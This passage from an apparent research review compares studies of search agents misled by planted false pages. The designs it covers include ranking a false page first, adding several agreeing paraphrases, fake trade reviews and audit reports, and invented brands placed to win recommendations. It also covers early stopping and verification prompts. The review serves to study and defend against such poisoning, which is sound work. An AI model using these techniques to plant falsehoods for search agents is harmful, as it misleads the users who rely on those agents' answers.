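Targeting doesn't explain the whole range, because *d* also varies between experiments. It depends partly on how much work it takes to find the truth. When a report stating the true answer outright replaced one of the two chains of records in *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the noisy corpus rose from 12 to 63 of 100 tasks, and its conditional deference fell from 84.0 to 35.8 per cent. Picking at random between the two direct claims would mean choosing the false one half the time, so GPT-5.4 did only moderately better than chance, even though it could have checked the claims against the remaining chain of records.

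A score of 63 is 18 points below the original clean score of 81. The real loss is probably larger, because a report that states the answer would raise the clean score too. If the clean score rose to 100, the loss would be 37 points, which is still far below the original loss of 69.

The *DRNOISE* stopping model suggests why directness could matter so much, since each extra step gives the agent another chance to stop. Its general version also allows for searches that make no progress. Let *s* again be the chance of stopping before each search, now as an upper limit, and let *p* be the lowest chance that a search completes one of the *m* steps. With no limit on searches, the agent's chance of reaching the refutation is at least

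[ (1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*) ]^*m*

With invented values of 0.3 for *s* and 0.5 for *p*, this is 54 per cent if the refutation takes one step and 5 per cent if it takes five. These are worst cases. The researchers did not estimate *s* or *p* for real agents.

The retriever also affects how easily an agent finds the truth. With BM25 instead of embedding retrieval, GPT-5.4 solved 23 tasks on the clean corpus, down from 81. On the noisy corpus, it gave the planted answer to all 23. Its conditional deference was therefore 100 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for embedding retrieval, but this doesn't show that BM25 makes an agent easier to deceive.

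As the paper points out, the two percentages come from different sets of tasks. With embedding retrieval, GPT-5.4 did not defer to the false page on 13 of its 81 tasks. If the 23 tasks it solved with BM25 were all among those 81, its deference rate on them with embedding retrieval could be anywhere from 43 to 100 per cent, depending on how many of the 13 they included. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that the agent solves with both retrievers.

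Measured in points, however, the loss is larger with embedding retrieval (69) than with BM25 (23). An experimenter who used BM25 would report a loss one-third as large for the same model and the same false pages, only because the agent had fewer correct answers to lose.

Models also differ, even with the same tasks and tools. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 have almost the same clean accuracy, but MiMo's conditional deference is about 16 points higher. That gap is much smaller than the effect of stating the truth directly.

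### Where the false claim appears

The researchers also kept the false claim and changed the kind of page that made it:

| Kind of page | Correct on the noisy corpus | Conditional deference | Tasks in which GPT-5.4 retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum post | 35 of 100 | 54.3% | 99 |
| Trade review | 12 of 100 | 84.0% | 100 |
| Official audit report | 12 of 100 | 82.7% | 94 |

The agent found all three versions in nearly every task, so retrieval doesn't explain the difference. The forum post fooled GPT-5.4 much less often, but still on more than half of the tasks the model could solve. The post was also hedged, so the test can't show whether the doubtful source, the tentative wording, or both made it less effective.

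The audit report misled the agent no more often than the trade review did, and their results differed by only one task. A trade review may already look respectable enough, or there may have been little room to rise above 84 per cent. Either way, someone trying to mislead this agent doesn't need to fake an audit report.

### How many false pages agree

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) varied the number of pages that make the same false claim. They used 1,114 multi-step questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, one known passage states the answer. A language model wrote a short false claim, and the team added one, three or eight paraphrases of it. In a parallel condition, the added pages had the same text except that they gave the true answer.

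One false page overturned 29 to 48 per cent of the answers that the agents had got right on the clean corpus, and eight false pages overturned 58 to 66 per cent. These ranges cover three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, as well as Search-R1, a search agent built by training Qwen2.5 with rewards for correct answers. Larger models were no more resistant. With eight false pages, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the planted answer on 63 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so on 61 per cent.

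Yang and colleagues tested older and weaker models, yet their rate for one page is well below the 72.6 to 98.1 per cent of the strong models in *DRNOISE*. A likely reason is that a passage in their corpus states the true answer. When *DRNOISE* included a direct true report, GPT-5.4's rate was 35.8 per cent, which is within the range that Yang and colleagues found. The models and questions differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that how directly the true answer is stated explains a good deal of the difference between the two studies.

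Eight agreeing false pages also crowd out the evidence. The agents could search at most four times and received three passages per search, so they saw at most 12 passages, and the eight paraphrases could make up two-thirds of them. For Qwen2.5-7B and two further-trained versions, the share of runs that retrieved the passage with the evidence fell from 53–72 per cent with one false page to 20–31 per cent with eight.

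The true paraphrases are a useful control because they take up the same space as the false ones. Eight true paraphrases raised accuracy from 17–26 per cent to 48–57 per cent, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9 per cent. Crowding alone can't produce such different results, so most of the gap must come from the pages' content.

As with Qwen3-32B in *DRNOISE*, the drop in accuracy understates the harm because the baseline is low. Eight false pages overturned more than half of the correct answers, but accuracy can't have fallen by more than 21 points, because the best of these agents started at 26 per cent.

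In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, by contrast, extra planted documents made little difference, perhaps because there was often no page with the true answer for them to displace. Copies probably do more harm when the agent would otherwise have found such a page.

An unsigned online summary, Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, describes a developer's test of nine open models. It reports that average accuracy fell by 22 points when several fake pages repeated the same falsehood around one real source. The drop is in the same direction as the *EchoSpec* result, but the figure is weak evidence because the summary names no paper and omits the number of questions and the starting accuracy. It also reports that the models easily spotted isolated lies, which seems to conflict with *DRNOISE*. A possible reason is that EchoNet tests how models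 weigh search results against what they learned in training, which may have included many of the answers.

### False, irrelevant and disreputable pages

"Noisy" can also mean different things in different studies. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tests three of these meanings separately by replacing the search engine with a simulator. For each query, a language model writes one document of about 100 words. The experimenters set separate probabilities that the document is factually correct, relevant to the query, and trustworthy in appearance, then lowered one probability at a time while keeping the other two at 100 per cent. Twelve systems each attempted 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus.

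The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the 12 systems.

| Quality lowered | 100% of documents good | 50% good | 0% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 65.8 | 47.5 | 17.1 |
| Relevance | 65.8 | 58.3 | 17.7 |
| Trustworthy appearance | 65.8 | 64.7 | 56.8 |

The middle column is the most informative about false content. In its first two rows, half of the documents are true and relevant, and the rest are false in one row and irrelevant in the other. False documents lowered the score by 18.3 points and irrelevant ones by 7.5, a difference of about 11 points. This is close to a replacement design, and because each search returns only one document, a false page can't push a true one down a list.

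When no document was any good, false and irrelevant documents did almost equal damage to accuracy, since neither kind contained the answer. But agents failed in different ways. With false documents they gave a confident wrong answer about 13 points more often, while with irrelevant ones they more often declined to answer or used up their 100 searches. (The paper's two breakdowns disagree on the levels, with wrong answers at 49 and 37 per cent in one and about 42 and 30 in the other, but the gap is the same in both.)

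Pages that merely looked disreputable did the least harm. Rousseau and colleagues had the simulator write accurate information in the style of clickbait and attach web addresses from a list of misleading and fake sites. Search-R1's score barely changed, from 80.2 per cent with respectable pages to 79.0 with disreputable ones. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, set to high reasoning effort, fell from 63.2 to 33.0 per cent, mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit. This caution lowered its score because the pages were accurate, but similar caution would have raised it in *DRNOISE*, where the forum post was false.

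Results differed widely between the two question sets because the systems could answer far more of the HotpotQA questions from memory. With only false documents, they still answered 33.8 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 0.3 per cent of BrowseComp-Plus questions. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 65.5 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly with no search tool and 60 per cent with only false documents, so the false documents lowered its accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. It could answer only about 2 per cent of BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory.

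The false documents were also fairly crude. The simulator had instructions to introduce severe errors, and one sample document describes Claude Debussy as a seventeenth-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. A model that learned even basic facts about Debussy in training can detect these errors. It has no such protection on obscure subjects, so experiments on well-known facts will tend to find smaller losses.

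The size of the loss also depends on the baseline score. With only false documents, Search-R1 lost 69.7 points and ASearcher, another open search agent, lost 5.0. ASearcher had the smallest loss but was also the weakest system, scoring just 16.5 per cent with good documents, partly because it often failed to produce an answer in the required format. Nearly the whole published range of losses therefore appears within one experiment, on the same questions.

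*AgentNoiseBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, divides faulty tool output into finer categories. In its example, an airline's system should report that a reservation includes one bag. The false version reports three. Another version keeps the correct number but adds what the benchmark calls a misleading signal, a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free. This version isn't a misleading document in the sense used for search agents, because it still states the correct number.

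Averaged over 14 model configurations, the scores on HotpotQA were as follows.

| Tool output | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 34.9 |
| Incomplete | 32.9 |
| Misleading signal | 32.5 |
| Redundant | 32.5 |
| False | 28.9 |
| Failed call | 20.4 |

False output lowered scores by 6.0 points, while misleading signals lowered them by 2.4, no more than redundant text did. An average over all these kinds of noise would be a poor measure of the harm from deception. The loss from false output is probably small because the baseline is low and models already know many HotpotQA answers. The benchmark's rules also require every task to remain solvable after the noise is added. Failed tool calls lowered scores much more, so even on questions that a model can partly answer from memory, losing the tool can be worse than receiving some false output.

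*AgentNoiseBench* reports larger and more uneven losses from false tool output on its delivery tasks, but these results are less reliable. For eight of nine models without extended reasoning, the delivery score with false output matches, to the decimal, the score the paper gives elsewhere for users who probe the limits of the rules, and the ninth is nearly the same. This looks like a copying error, and it weakens the evidence that false output affects these models very unevenly.

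### Settings that the studies changed together

The effect of position in the results is harder to assess because the Synthetic Web benchmark always ranks the false article first. Its measured losses therefore combine the effect of the falsehood with the effect of the top rank. An experimenter could separate the two by placing the same article at ranks one, three, five and ten for the same questions. Placing a neutral article at the top in another condition would show how much of the loss comes from pushing the other results down.

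The studies also differ in how many documents each search returns: one in *DeepStress*, three in *EchoSpec*, five in *DRNOISE* and ten in Synthetic Web. A single false page can therefore be anywhere from a tenth to all of what a search returns. None of these studies varied the length of the list while keeping the false page the same, so it is unclear how much a longer list would help. It might expose the agent to more true pages, but it would also make a low-ranked false page more likely to appear.

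The form of the task may matter most for the dispute between the moderate and more alarming views, because VeriTrip scores long plans and DRNOISE scores single answers. But the two also differ in their models, their corpora and the origins of their false pages, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task's form.

An experimenter could test this directly by combining 20 *DRNOISE* questions into one research report, adding a false page for only one of them, and scoring each answer separately. If GPT-5.4 handled each question as it does alone, the formula predicts an average loss of about 3.3 points. A much smaller loss would mean that agents check claims more carefully in longer work, and a larger one would mean that a false page also damages answers to unrelated questions.

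## Whether agents fail to find the evidence or fail to use it

An agent that wrongly names Orison Fabrication in the supplier task may never have seen the record that rules Orison out, or it may have read the record and still relied on the trade review. These failures need different remedies, because a better search engine can't help an agent that already has the evidence. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates retrieving evidence from integrating it for this reason.

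Retrieval itself involves several steps, and a false page can do harm at each of them:

| Step | How a false page can do harm | What the search log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | It pushes a true record below the cut-off | The same query returns fewer supporting documents |
| Choosing the next query | It draws the agent towards the false answer | Queries about Orison and none about its rivals |
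| Deciding to stop | It makes the task look finished | Fewer searches and missing records |
| Weighing the evidence | It outweighs true records the agent has read | A false answer after a refuting record has appeared |

Finding evidence and using it affect each other. An agent judges evidence throughout the search, and it may stop searching once it has accepted what the trade review says. A low number of searches can therefore result from poor weighing of evidence, as well as cause the agent to miss evidence.

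### Errors when nobody plants a false page

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that most errors in web search come from retrieval. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports in six languages to each of six commercial chatbots with web search. The chatbots got 1,497 of the 12,600 answers wrong, and three language models sorted these errors into eight categories by majority vote.

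In 38.8 per cent of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough to answer from. In another 32.7 per cent, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Together, these two groups made up 71.5 per cent of the errors. The chatbot misread the right source in only 3.3 per cent, and overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs in 8.2 per cent.

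Errors involving pages with different details are hard to classify as failures to find evidence or failures to use it. For example, a BBC Hindi report said that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language sources said 10 to 12 per cent. If a chatbot found an English source and repeated its figure, the answer counts as a retrieval error because the chatbot had not found a page with the 7 per cent figure. In a clean-versus-noisy experiment, the same behaviour would count as accepting a misleading document without checking it. Without these cases, the share of errors that clearly come from retrieval falls to 38.8 per cent, which is still the largest category.

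Suzgun and colleagues also point out that the chatbot's own model writes the queries and selects the sources, so "retrieval" here covers more than the search engine. The sorting of errors was also uncertain, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5 per cent of them. Each judge chose a different category for 9.4 per cent, and those were settled by a preset order of priority.

*CocoonBench* (2026) analyses the search in more detail, using questions whose evidence is spread across several languages. In 65.7 per cent of the errors it could classify, the agent had not covered the languages it needed. The agent usually did switch languages, but in 22.2 per cent of errors it moved to an unhelpful one, and in 37.8 per cent it reached some of the right ones but stopped before covering them all. Only 1.9 per cent of errors came after strong evidence for the answer had appeared.

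Both studies suggest that models rarely make mistakes once they have the right evidence. But Suzgun and colleagues planted no false pages, and *CocoonBench* tests whether agents search in the right languages. Even a model that reads correct pages well may reject one that another page contradicts.

Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in the question itself, such as who had done something. xAI's Grok 4 noticed the false detail in 59 per cent of 100 such questions, and its accuracy on altered questions was 70 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed it in 78 per cent, but its accuracy was only 46 per cent. An agent can therefore notice a false detail and still answer incorrectly, or answer correctly without mentioning the error.

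### What GPT-5.4 retrieved on the noisy corpus

The search logs in *DRNOISE* help show where the agent fails. With the false page present, GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one true record in all 100 runs, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of complete chains of records it retrieved fell from 45 to 16. It retrieved a complete chain in only 10 of the 68 tasks where its answer switched from the correct one to the planted one.

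The drop in the share of tasks with a complete chain is the nearest published measure of how much session recall an agent loses because of a false page. It probably overstates the loss, because a chain with one record missing counts the same as a chain with no records found. Each chain has about eight records (1,650 records across 100 tasks with two chains each). If an agent found each record independently, a fall in session recall from about 84 to 73 per cent would be enough to cut the share of tasks with a complete chain from 45 to 16 per cent. Real searches don't find records independently, so the recall figures of 84 and 73 per cent are not estimates for GPT-5.4.

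The same figures give a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from ranking. Each search returns five documents, so the agent saw about 35.5 results per task on the clean corpus and 22.5 on the noisy one, counting repeats. It saw 13 fewer results because it ran 2.6 fewer searches. The false page can take at most one place per search, or 4.5 per task. The agent therefore lost at least about three times as many results by stopping earlier as it did to the false page. This calculation does not account for the quality of the queries, which may also have changed. Running the clean session's queries on the noisy index would help separate that effect from ranking.

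The other 58 switched answers did not necessarily happen because the agent lacked evidence. On the clean corpus, GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly but retrieved a complete chain in only 45, so it must have solved at least 36 without one. It might have combined records from both chains, ruled out the other candidates, or guessed correctly. An agent can answer correctly with an incomplete chain, and such a chain can easily contain enough evidence to refute a wrong answer.

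On the noisy corpus, GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete chain of records for the true answer in 16 runs, and it still gave the planted false answer in at least 10 of them (62.5 per cent). Sixteen runs is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain as a failure to find evidence.

### Three runs that went wrong

*DRNOISE* closely examines three failed runs, chosen to represent different situations. GPT-5.4 had answered all three tasks correctly on the clean corpus.

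One task asks for the code name of an archived sample. The agent ran two searches, and both returned the false page and the same four true records. The records listed the archive key for each name, but nothing the agent had seen linked the experiment to a key, so both the true name, Blue Heron, and the false one, Silver Larch, were still possible. The agent stopped searching and answered Silver Larch. On the clean corpus, it had run four searches.

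Another task asks which branch had working solar panels, an online battery, and a June power cut that it fixed in under two hours. The false page named the Brookmere branch. A record the agent retrieved listed Brookmere's battery as under maintenance in June, which rules the branch out. The agent still answered Brookmere, after four searches compared with eight on the clean corpus.

The last case is another supplier task. By the seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings had a current certificate and had made three deliveries on time. It also had a record of a delivery from Rook Machining, the supplier named on the false page, that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. That record appeared again in the ninth search, but the agent still wrongly answered Rook Machining. On the clean corpus, it had needed only five searches.

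These cases prove that both kinds of failure occur. They can't show how common each one is, because the researchers picked them for contrast.

### Giving the model all the records at once

To test whether GPT-5.4 could resolve the conflicts, the researchers removed search and put every record for a task in the prompt. The model answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false page. With the page included, it answered 91 correctly and gave the planted answer in 8, compared with 87 planted answers when it had to search.

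The model failed only nine tasks in this test, so at least 59 of the 68 tasks where it had switched to the planted answer must be among the 91 successes. It could therefore weigh the false page correctly against the records for most of the tasks it had gotten wrong.

This result doesn't prove that search causes nearly all of the problem and weighing the evidence only a small part, because the test changes several things at once. It removes querying, ranking and stopping, along with the unrelated documents that a search brings back. It also puts the records side by side in one prompt, whereas a search agent reads them over several turns, often after it has read the false answer. The researchers say that the test doesn't isolate the share of failures due to stopping.

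The contrast with the 16 complete-chain runs suggests that these other differences matter. GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer in 8 per cent of tasks when it had all the records in one prompt, and in at least 62.5 per cent of the runs in which its own searches had found a complete chain. The runs are not a random sample of tasks, and a prompt with both chains contains more evidence than a search that finds one. Still, the gap is so large that the model probably weighs evidence worse during a search than when it only has to compare documents.

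*Is Deep Research Reliable?* supports the same conclusion. Before using a planted document, the researchers had five language models with search tools check whether its central claim was real, and they kept the document only if all five judged it misleading. Three of those models later ran the research agents. They had rejected every planted document when asked to check it, but their reports endorsed the same false conclusions more than half the time. Agents evidently scrutinize documents less when their task is to write a report.

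### A model of stopping too early

The mathematical model in *DRNOISE* keeps finding and using apart. It starts from a point where the agent has seen the false claim and nothing yet contradicts it. Let *r* be the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops, meaning true records that together rule out the false answer. The probability *d* that it gives the false answer is then

*d* = (1 − *r*)δ₀ + *r*δ₁

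δ₀ is the probability that the agent gives the false answer when it stops without a refutation, and δ₁ is that probability when it has one. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any agent. A failure to find evidence makes *r* small, and a failure to use it makes δ₁ large.

The published counts allow a rough illustration if we treat a complete chain as the refutation. GPT-5.4 had one in 16 of 100 noisy runs, so *r* is 0.16. If 10 of those 16 runs ended in the planted answer, δ₁ is 0.625. The other 77 planted answers came from the remaining 84 runs, so δ₀ is 0.917, and the equation gives

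*d* = 0.84 × 0.917 + 0.16 × 0.625 = 0.87

If the agent always found a complete chain but used it no better, *d* would fall only to 0.625, so improving retrieval might achieve little if δ₁ stays high. This calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate of the real quantities. A single record can refute a false answer, so the true *r* is probably well above 0.16, and runs with a complete chain may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

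Early stopping lowers *r*. In the simple case described earlier, where the refutation takes *m* searches and the agent may stop before each one with probability *s*, *r* is (1 − *s*)^*m*. The risk of a false answer is then

*d* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of stopping at each of three stages, *r* is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the risk of a false answer is 48.8 per cent. Allowing more searches would not reduce this risk, because an agent that has stopped doesn't use them. GPT-5.4 could make 100 search calls per task but averaged fewer than five.

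This case assumes that the agent uses a refutation perfectly (δ₁ = 0). If δ₁ were 0.625, the risk would be 0.488 + 0.512 × 0.625, or about 81 per cent.

The general version also allows for searches that make no progress. Its limits on the chances of stopping and of making progress must hold at every point in the search, not just on average. The limit on progress is hard to meet. For example, an agent that never thinks to look for delivery times has no chance of progress towards a refutation that depends on them, even though the records are in the corpus, and the model then guarantees nothing. The parameters don't come from real runs, so the 48.8 per cent is a possible effect of early stopping, not a measured one.

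### When agents search just as much and still fail

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) found that accuracy fell without a comparable drop in searching. With the false article at the top of the search results, GPT-5's accuracy was 46.9 points lower than with the standard results, but it averaged 6.61 tool calls, compared with 6.45.

A flat average can hide large differences between runs. Many failures came after only one or two calls. In one, GPT-4o ran a single search, opened the false article, and gave that article's figure for the legal penalty. Other failures came after long searches. GPT-5 made 162 calls to put a series of regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong. On the penalty question, it sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. On another question, OpenAI's o1 answered after ten calls that the data were incomplete,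 although several articles contained the answer.

Shah and Ozgur conclude that agents are limited by how well they integrate evidence, not by how much they search. That conclusion fits the long runs better than the short ones, since an agent that stops after one article has almost no evidence to integrate.

Why did searching fall by more than a third in *DRNOISE* and not at all here? The most likely reason is how each benchmark presents the truth. In *DRNOISE* the agent has to assemble the answer from several records, so accepting the false page saves a lot of work. In the penalty example, at least four articles state the correct figure outright, and an agent can finish quickly whichever figure it accepts. (Shah and Ozgur write that no single document contains the complete answer, but their own example seems to contradict this.)

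The false articles differ too. The one about the penalty gives the agent a reason to discount the correct figure, while the one in the supplier task doesn't mention the true answer.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. The agents in *DRNOISE* have only a search tool, while those in *Synthetic Web* can also open articles, and its total includes both actions. If an agent opened the false article but ran one fewer search, its total would not change. The sceptical instructions in *Synthetic Web* may also keep agents searching, and the two benchmarks tested different models. Separate counts of searches and opened articles would show whether the combined total explains any of the disagreement.

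Shah and Ozgur suggest that the failures come from "positional anchoring", meaning that agents rely too heavily on the top-ranked result and don't look for independent support. They relate this to earlier findings that language models pay more attention to the beginning and end of a long text than to the middle. They call their explanation a hypothesis because they didn't move the false article to other ranks or measure the models' attention.

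*Is Deep Research Reliable?* did vary the rank, and its results count against the idea, at least for long reports. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2 per cent of reports when the planted documents were at the front of the results, 65.5 per cent when they were spread through the list, and 64.5 per cent when they were at the back. The timing experiment also fits the idea poorly, because agents adopted the false conclusion least often when the documents entered before the research began. However, rank could matter more for a *Synthetic Web* agent, which sees ten titles and snippets and has to choose which articles to open, whereas an agent writing a report may take in most of the results.

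Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with invented consumer brands in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, and their results also suggest that checking is not enough. Agents given a cautionary prompt obtained independent evidence in about 17 per cent of runs, regardless of how well supported the brand appeared. Yet they recommended the brand more often as its apparent support grew, from 28.6 to 38.6 per cent of runs.

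### How false evidence changes the plan

Long research tasks add another risk, because what an agent reads early can determine what it looks for next. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-researcher, an open-source agent that searches once before it plans, divides the topic into smaller questions, and researches each one. If that first search returns a misleading document, the agent may write a question that assumes the document's claim is true. Searching on that question then tends to return more documents that make the same claim.

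The team ran 25 research queries with up to five planted documents for each. To reach the agent, a planted document had to outrank real web pages for one of a fixed number of places. With five planted documents, 26.4 per cent of the claims in the final reports matched the planted material, with causes and overall framing weighted more heavily than simple facts. The share was lowest for reports comparing methods (14.2 per cent) and highest for forecasts of trends (35.1 per cent), perhaps because a forecast has fewer firm facts to check against.

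More rounds of research did not help. With three planted documents, the share stayed between 13 and 16 per cent at every depth the team tried. In shallow reports the misleading material appeared openly as a slant on the topic, while in deeper ones it appeared as apparently factual statements, which a reader would find harder to recognise as one source's opinion.

Pan and colleagues then had the agent refer back to the original question each time it wrote a follow-up question. On ten queries, this cut the share of affected claims from 38.5 to 18.3 per cent. Since the change acts only on the follow-up questions, much of the harm must have come through them. The scores may overstate the harm, because a claim counts as affected if it matches any claim in the planted documents. Those documents start from uncontroversial premises, so some of the matches may be true statements.

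Agents also plan badly when no one is misleading them. In *The Web Tool Trap*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured planning and trust separately in ten models, using BrowseBench, a set of 1,500 information-seeking queries. When the models had retrieved false information, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used it in 28.0 per cent of cases and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 67.7 per cent. These rates therefore measure how the models weigh retrieved information, not how well they search.

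For planning, they compared the number of steps in each model's search with the number an expert took. The average difference ranged from 2.4 steps for Claude to 4.7 for Llama. Some models put too many requirements into one query, and others ran several searches that largely repeated each other. The measure is crude because it ignores what the steps contain. An agent that matched the expert's step count with useless steps would get a perfect score, better than an agent that added a few sensible checks.

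The models that trusted false information most also tended to plan worst, but weaker models may simply be worse at both. A test of remedies on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, is more informative. Adjusting how it attended to retrieved text lowered its use of false information by 12.4 points. Adding better planning and training on when to search lowered it by only another 1.7 points, for a total of 14.1. Guo and colleagues attribute the excessive trust to an attention mechanism that favours fluent text over accurate text. The result is consistent with that explanation, but they don't test it directly.

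In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested agents without web search. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, gives an agent a goal in a simulated world and written guidance that contains errors in some runs. The agent can discover the errors by acting on the guidance and seeing what happens. In the game tasks, for example, the guidance may include a weapon recipe that doesn't work. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and by people.

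| Guidance | Navigation, model | Navigation, people | Game, model | Game, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 96 | 70 | 61 |
| Incorrect | 72 | 72 | 12 | 44 |
| None | 30 | 44 | 16 | 33 |

In navigation, the model handled errors about as well as people did. In the game, it did slightly better than people when the guidance was correct but much worse when it was incorrect. With incorrect guidance, the model did no better than it did with none. The human scores are approximate because only five people took part, on a subset of the tasks.

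The other four models' completion rates also fell sharply when the game guidance was wrong, from between 44 and 69 per cent to between 16 and 26 per cent. With no guidance, they completed at most 10 per cent. These models did better with a partly wrong plan than with none, which may be why agents are slow to abandon such a plan.

Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mini up to three attempts at each task and let it reflect on its failures between them. In the game with incorrect guidance, it still completed only 12 per cent of tasks.

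## Whether verification prompts, further searching and reasoning restore accuracy

The easiest remedy to try is telling the agent to check its answer. *DRNOISE* added one of three instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt and reran the tasks on the noisy corpus, where the model had solved 12 of 100 without an added instruction.

| Added instruction | Correct on the noisy corpus | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
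| None | 12 of 100 | 84.0% |
| Verify the answer against the evidence and keep searching | 28 of 100 | 69.1% |
| Check any directly stated answer against the underlying records | 67 of 100 | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two independent records before answering | 64 of 100 | 21.0% |

The general instruction to verify, which any user might write, recovered 16 of the 69 points lost to the false page. GPT-5.4 still gave the planted answer on more than two-thirds of the tasks it could solve. The wording may be part of the reason. The instruction told the agent to "make sure the specific documents you retrieved actually support it", and in the supplier task the trade review does support Orison Fabrication, so an agent can follow the instruction exactly and still give the wrong answer.

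The two more specific instructions recovered 55 and 52 points. Both distinguish summaries that state an answer from the underlying records, and tell the agent to follow the records if the two conflict. In these tasks the records are always right and the summary is always wrong, so the instructions come close to describing the trap. The researchers therefore treat them as probes of what the model can do, not as fair tests of a defence. The corpus, retriever and search tool stayed the same, so GPT-5.4 could evidently do most of the necessary checking within an ordinary search. But a rule that favours records would mislead an agent if the records were out of date and the summary was a correction, and it would not protect against a false record.

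The side effects of adding an instruction are unknown. The deference rates are based on the 81 tasks that GPT-5.4 solved on the clean corpus with no added instruction. An instruction that made the agent distrust accurate summaries would lower its accuracy on the clean corpus, but detecting this would require a run on that corpus with the same instruction.

### A cautionary prompt and brands that don't exist

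Bi and colleagues tested their prompts with ten agents on a clean corpus and on noisy versions of it. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, consists of requests for shopping advice in Chinese. The clean corpus has 72,039 real web pages covering eight kinds of product and service, from sunscreen to travel agencies. Each noisy version adds 770 pages promoting 154 invented brands, with five pages per brand.

The three noisy versions make the same false claims with increasing apparent support. At level 1, a page typically just asserts the claim in a personal or community post. At level 2, the claim appears in a plausible guide or review. At level 3, several kinds of page seem to confirm it, for example with ratings or test reports. Every level has the same number of false pages, so differences between levels should come mainly from how the pages present the claim.

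Here, the agent has to notice that independent support for the brand is missing. No page in the clean corpus identifies the brand as fake, because nobody writes about a brand that doesn't exist. In the supplier task, by contrast, a record can prove that Orison Fabrication failed a condition.

Each agent answered 120 questions, half asking for a comparison or recommendation and half asking it to verify something. A search returned ten titles with their addresses and dates, and the agent had to open a page to read it. It had up to ten rounds, with several actions allowed in each. Bi and colleagues defined three rates:

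- The **fooled rate** is the share of runs that end by recommending an invented brand, among runs in which the agent saw that brand on a false page. Faint praise such as "worth considering" counts.
- The **verification yield** is the share of those same runs in which the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a page outside the planted set with substantial new evidence.
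- The **recovery rate** covers only runs in which the agent first favoured the brand and then obtained such evidence. It is the share of them that end without a recommendation of the brand.

The cautionary prompt included a warning that search results might contain disguised advertising, fake reviews and fake brands. It also included instructions to check a company's credentials, look for independent sources and admit when the evidence was thin, so writing it required some knowledge of the trap, as did the specific instructions in *DRNOISE*. The table gives fooled rates in per cent, first for the standard prompt and then for the cautionary one.

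| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 29.7 → 17.2 | 38.6 → 19.6 | 51.6 → 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 33.3 → 33.3 | 47.6 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 42.9 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 37.5 → 10.9 | 32.3 → 24.2 | 35.9 → 18.8 |

The prompt helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 a good deal and GPT-5.6-sol hardly at all. It cut the ten agents' simple average rate of bad recommendations by about a third at level 1, from 43.4 to 28.6 per cent, and by about a quarter at level 3, from 51.0 to 38.8 per cent.

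The rate for each agent has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 12 points, because only 64 of the 120 questions have an invented brand attached to them and the published percentages fit denominators of about 60. Chance could easily explain Kimi-K3's 8-point improvement at level 2, but not its 27-point improvement at level 1.

The fooled rate may also be too high when the agent has the cautionary prompt. A fixed set of rules decides whether an answer recommends the invented brand. A judge model, GPT-5.5, also scored how each answer handled the brand from 0 to 2, and was instructed to give 0 to any answer that recommended it. With the cautionary prompt, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 1.55, so at most 22.5 per cent of its answers can have scored 0. Yet the rules counted about 42 per cent as recommendations. For Claude Opus 4.8, at most 8.5 per cent can have scored 0, but the rules counted about 23 per cent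 as recommendations.

The two measures cover nearly the same runs, so one of them must be wrong fairly often. The rules might misclassify a cautious answer that discusses a brand before advising against it, or the judge might be too lenient. If the rules are wrong, the prompt helped more than the table indicates, perhaps even for GPT-5.6-sol.

### What further searching achieves

Bi and colleagues compared searching in several rounds with a single search in two models, Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. In the single-search version, the model received the full text of the top pages and had to answer immediately. Agents that could keep searching recommended invented brands less often with both prompts. This advantage remained when the comparison included only questions for which both versions had encountered the false pages, so avoiding those pages can't fully explain it.

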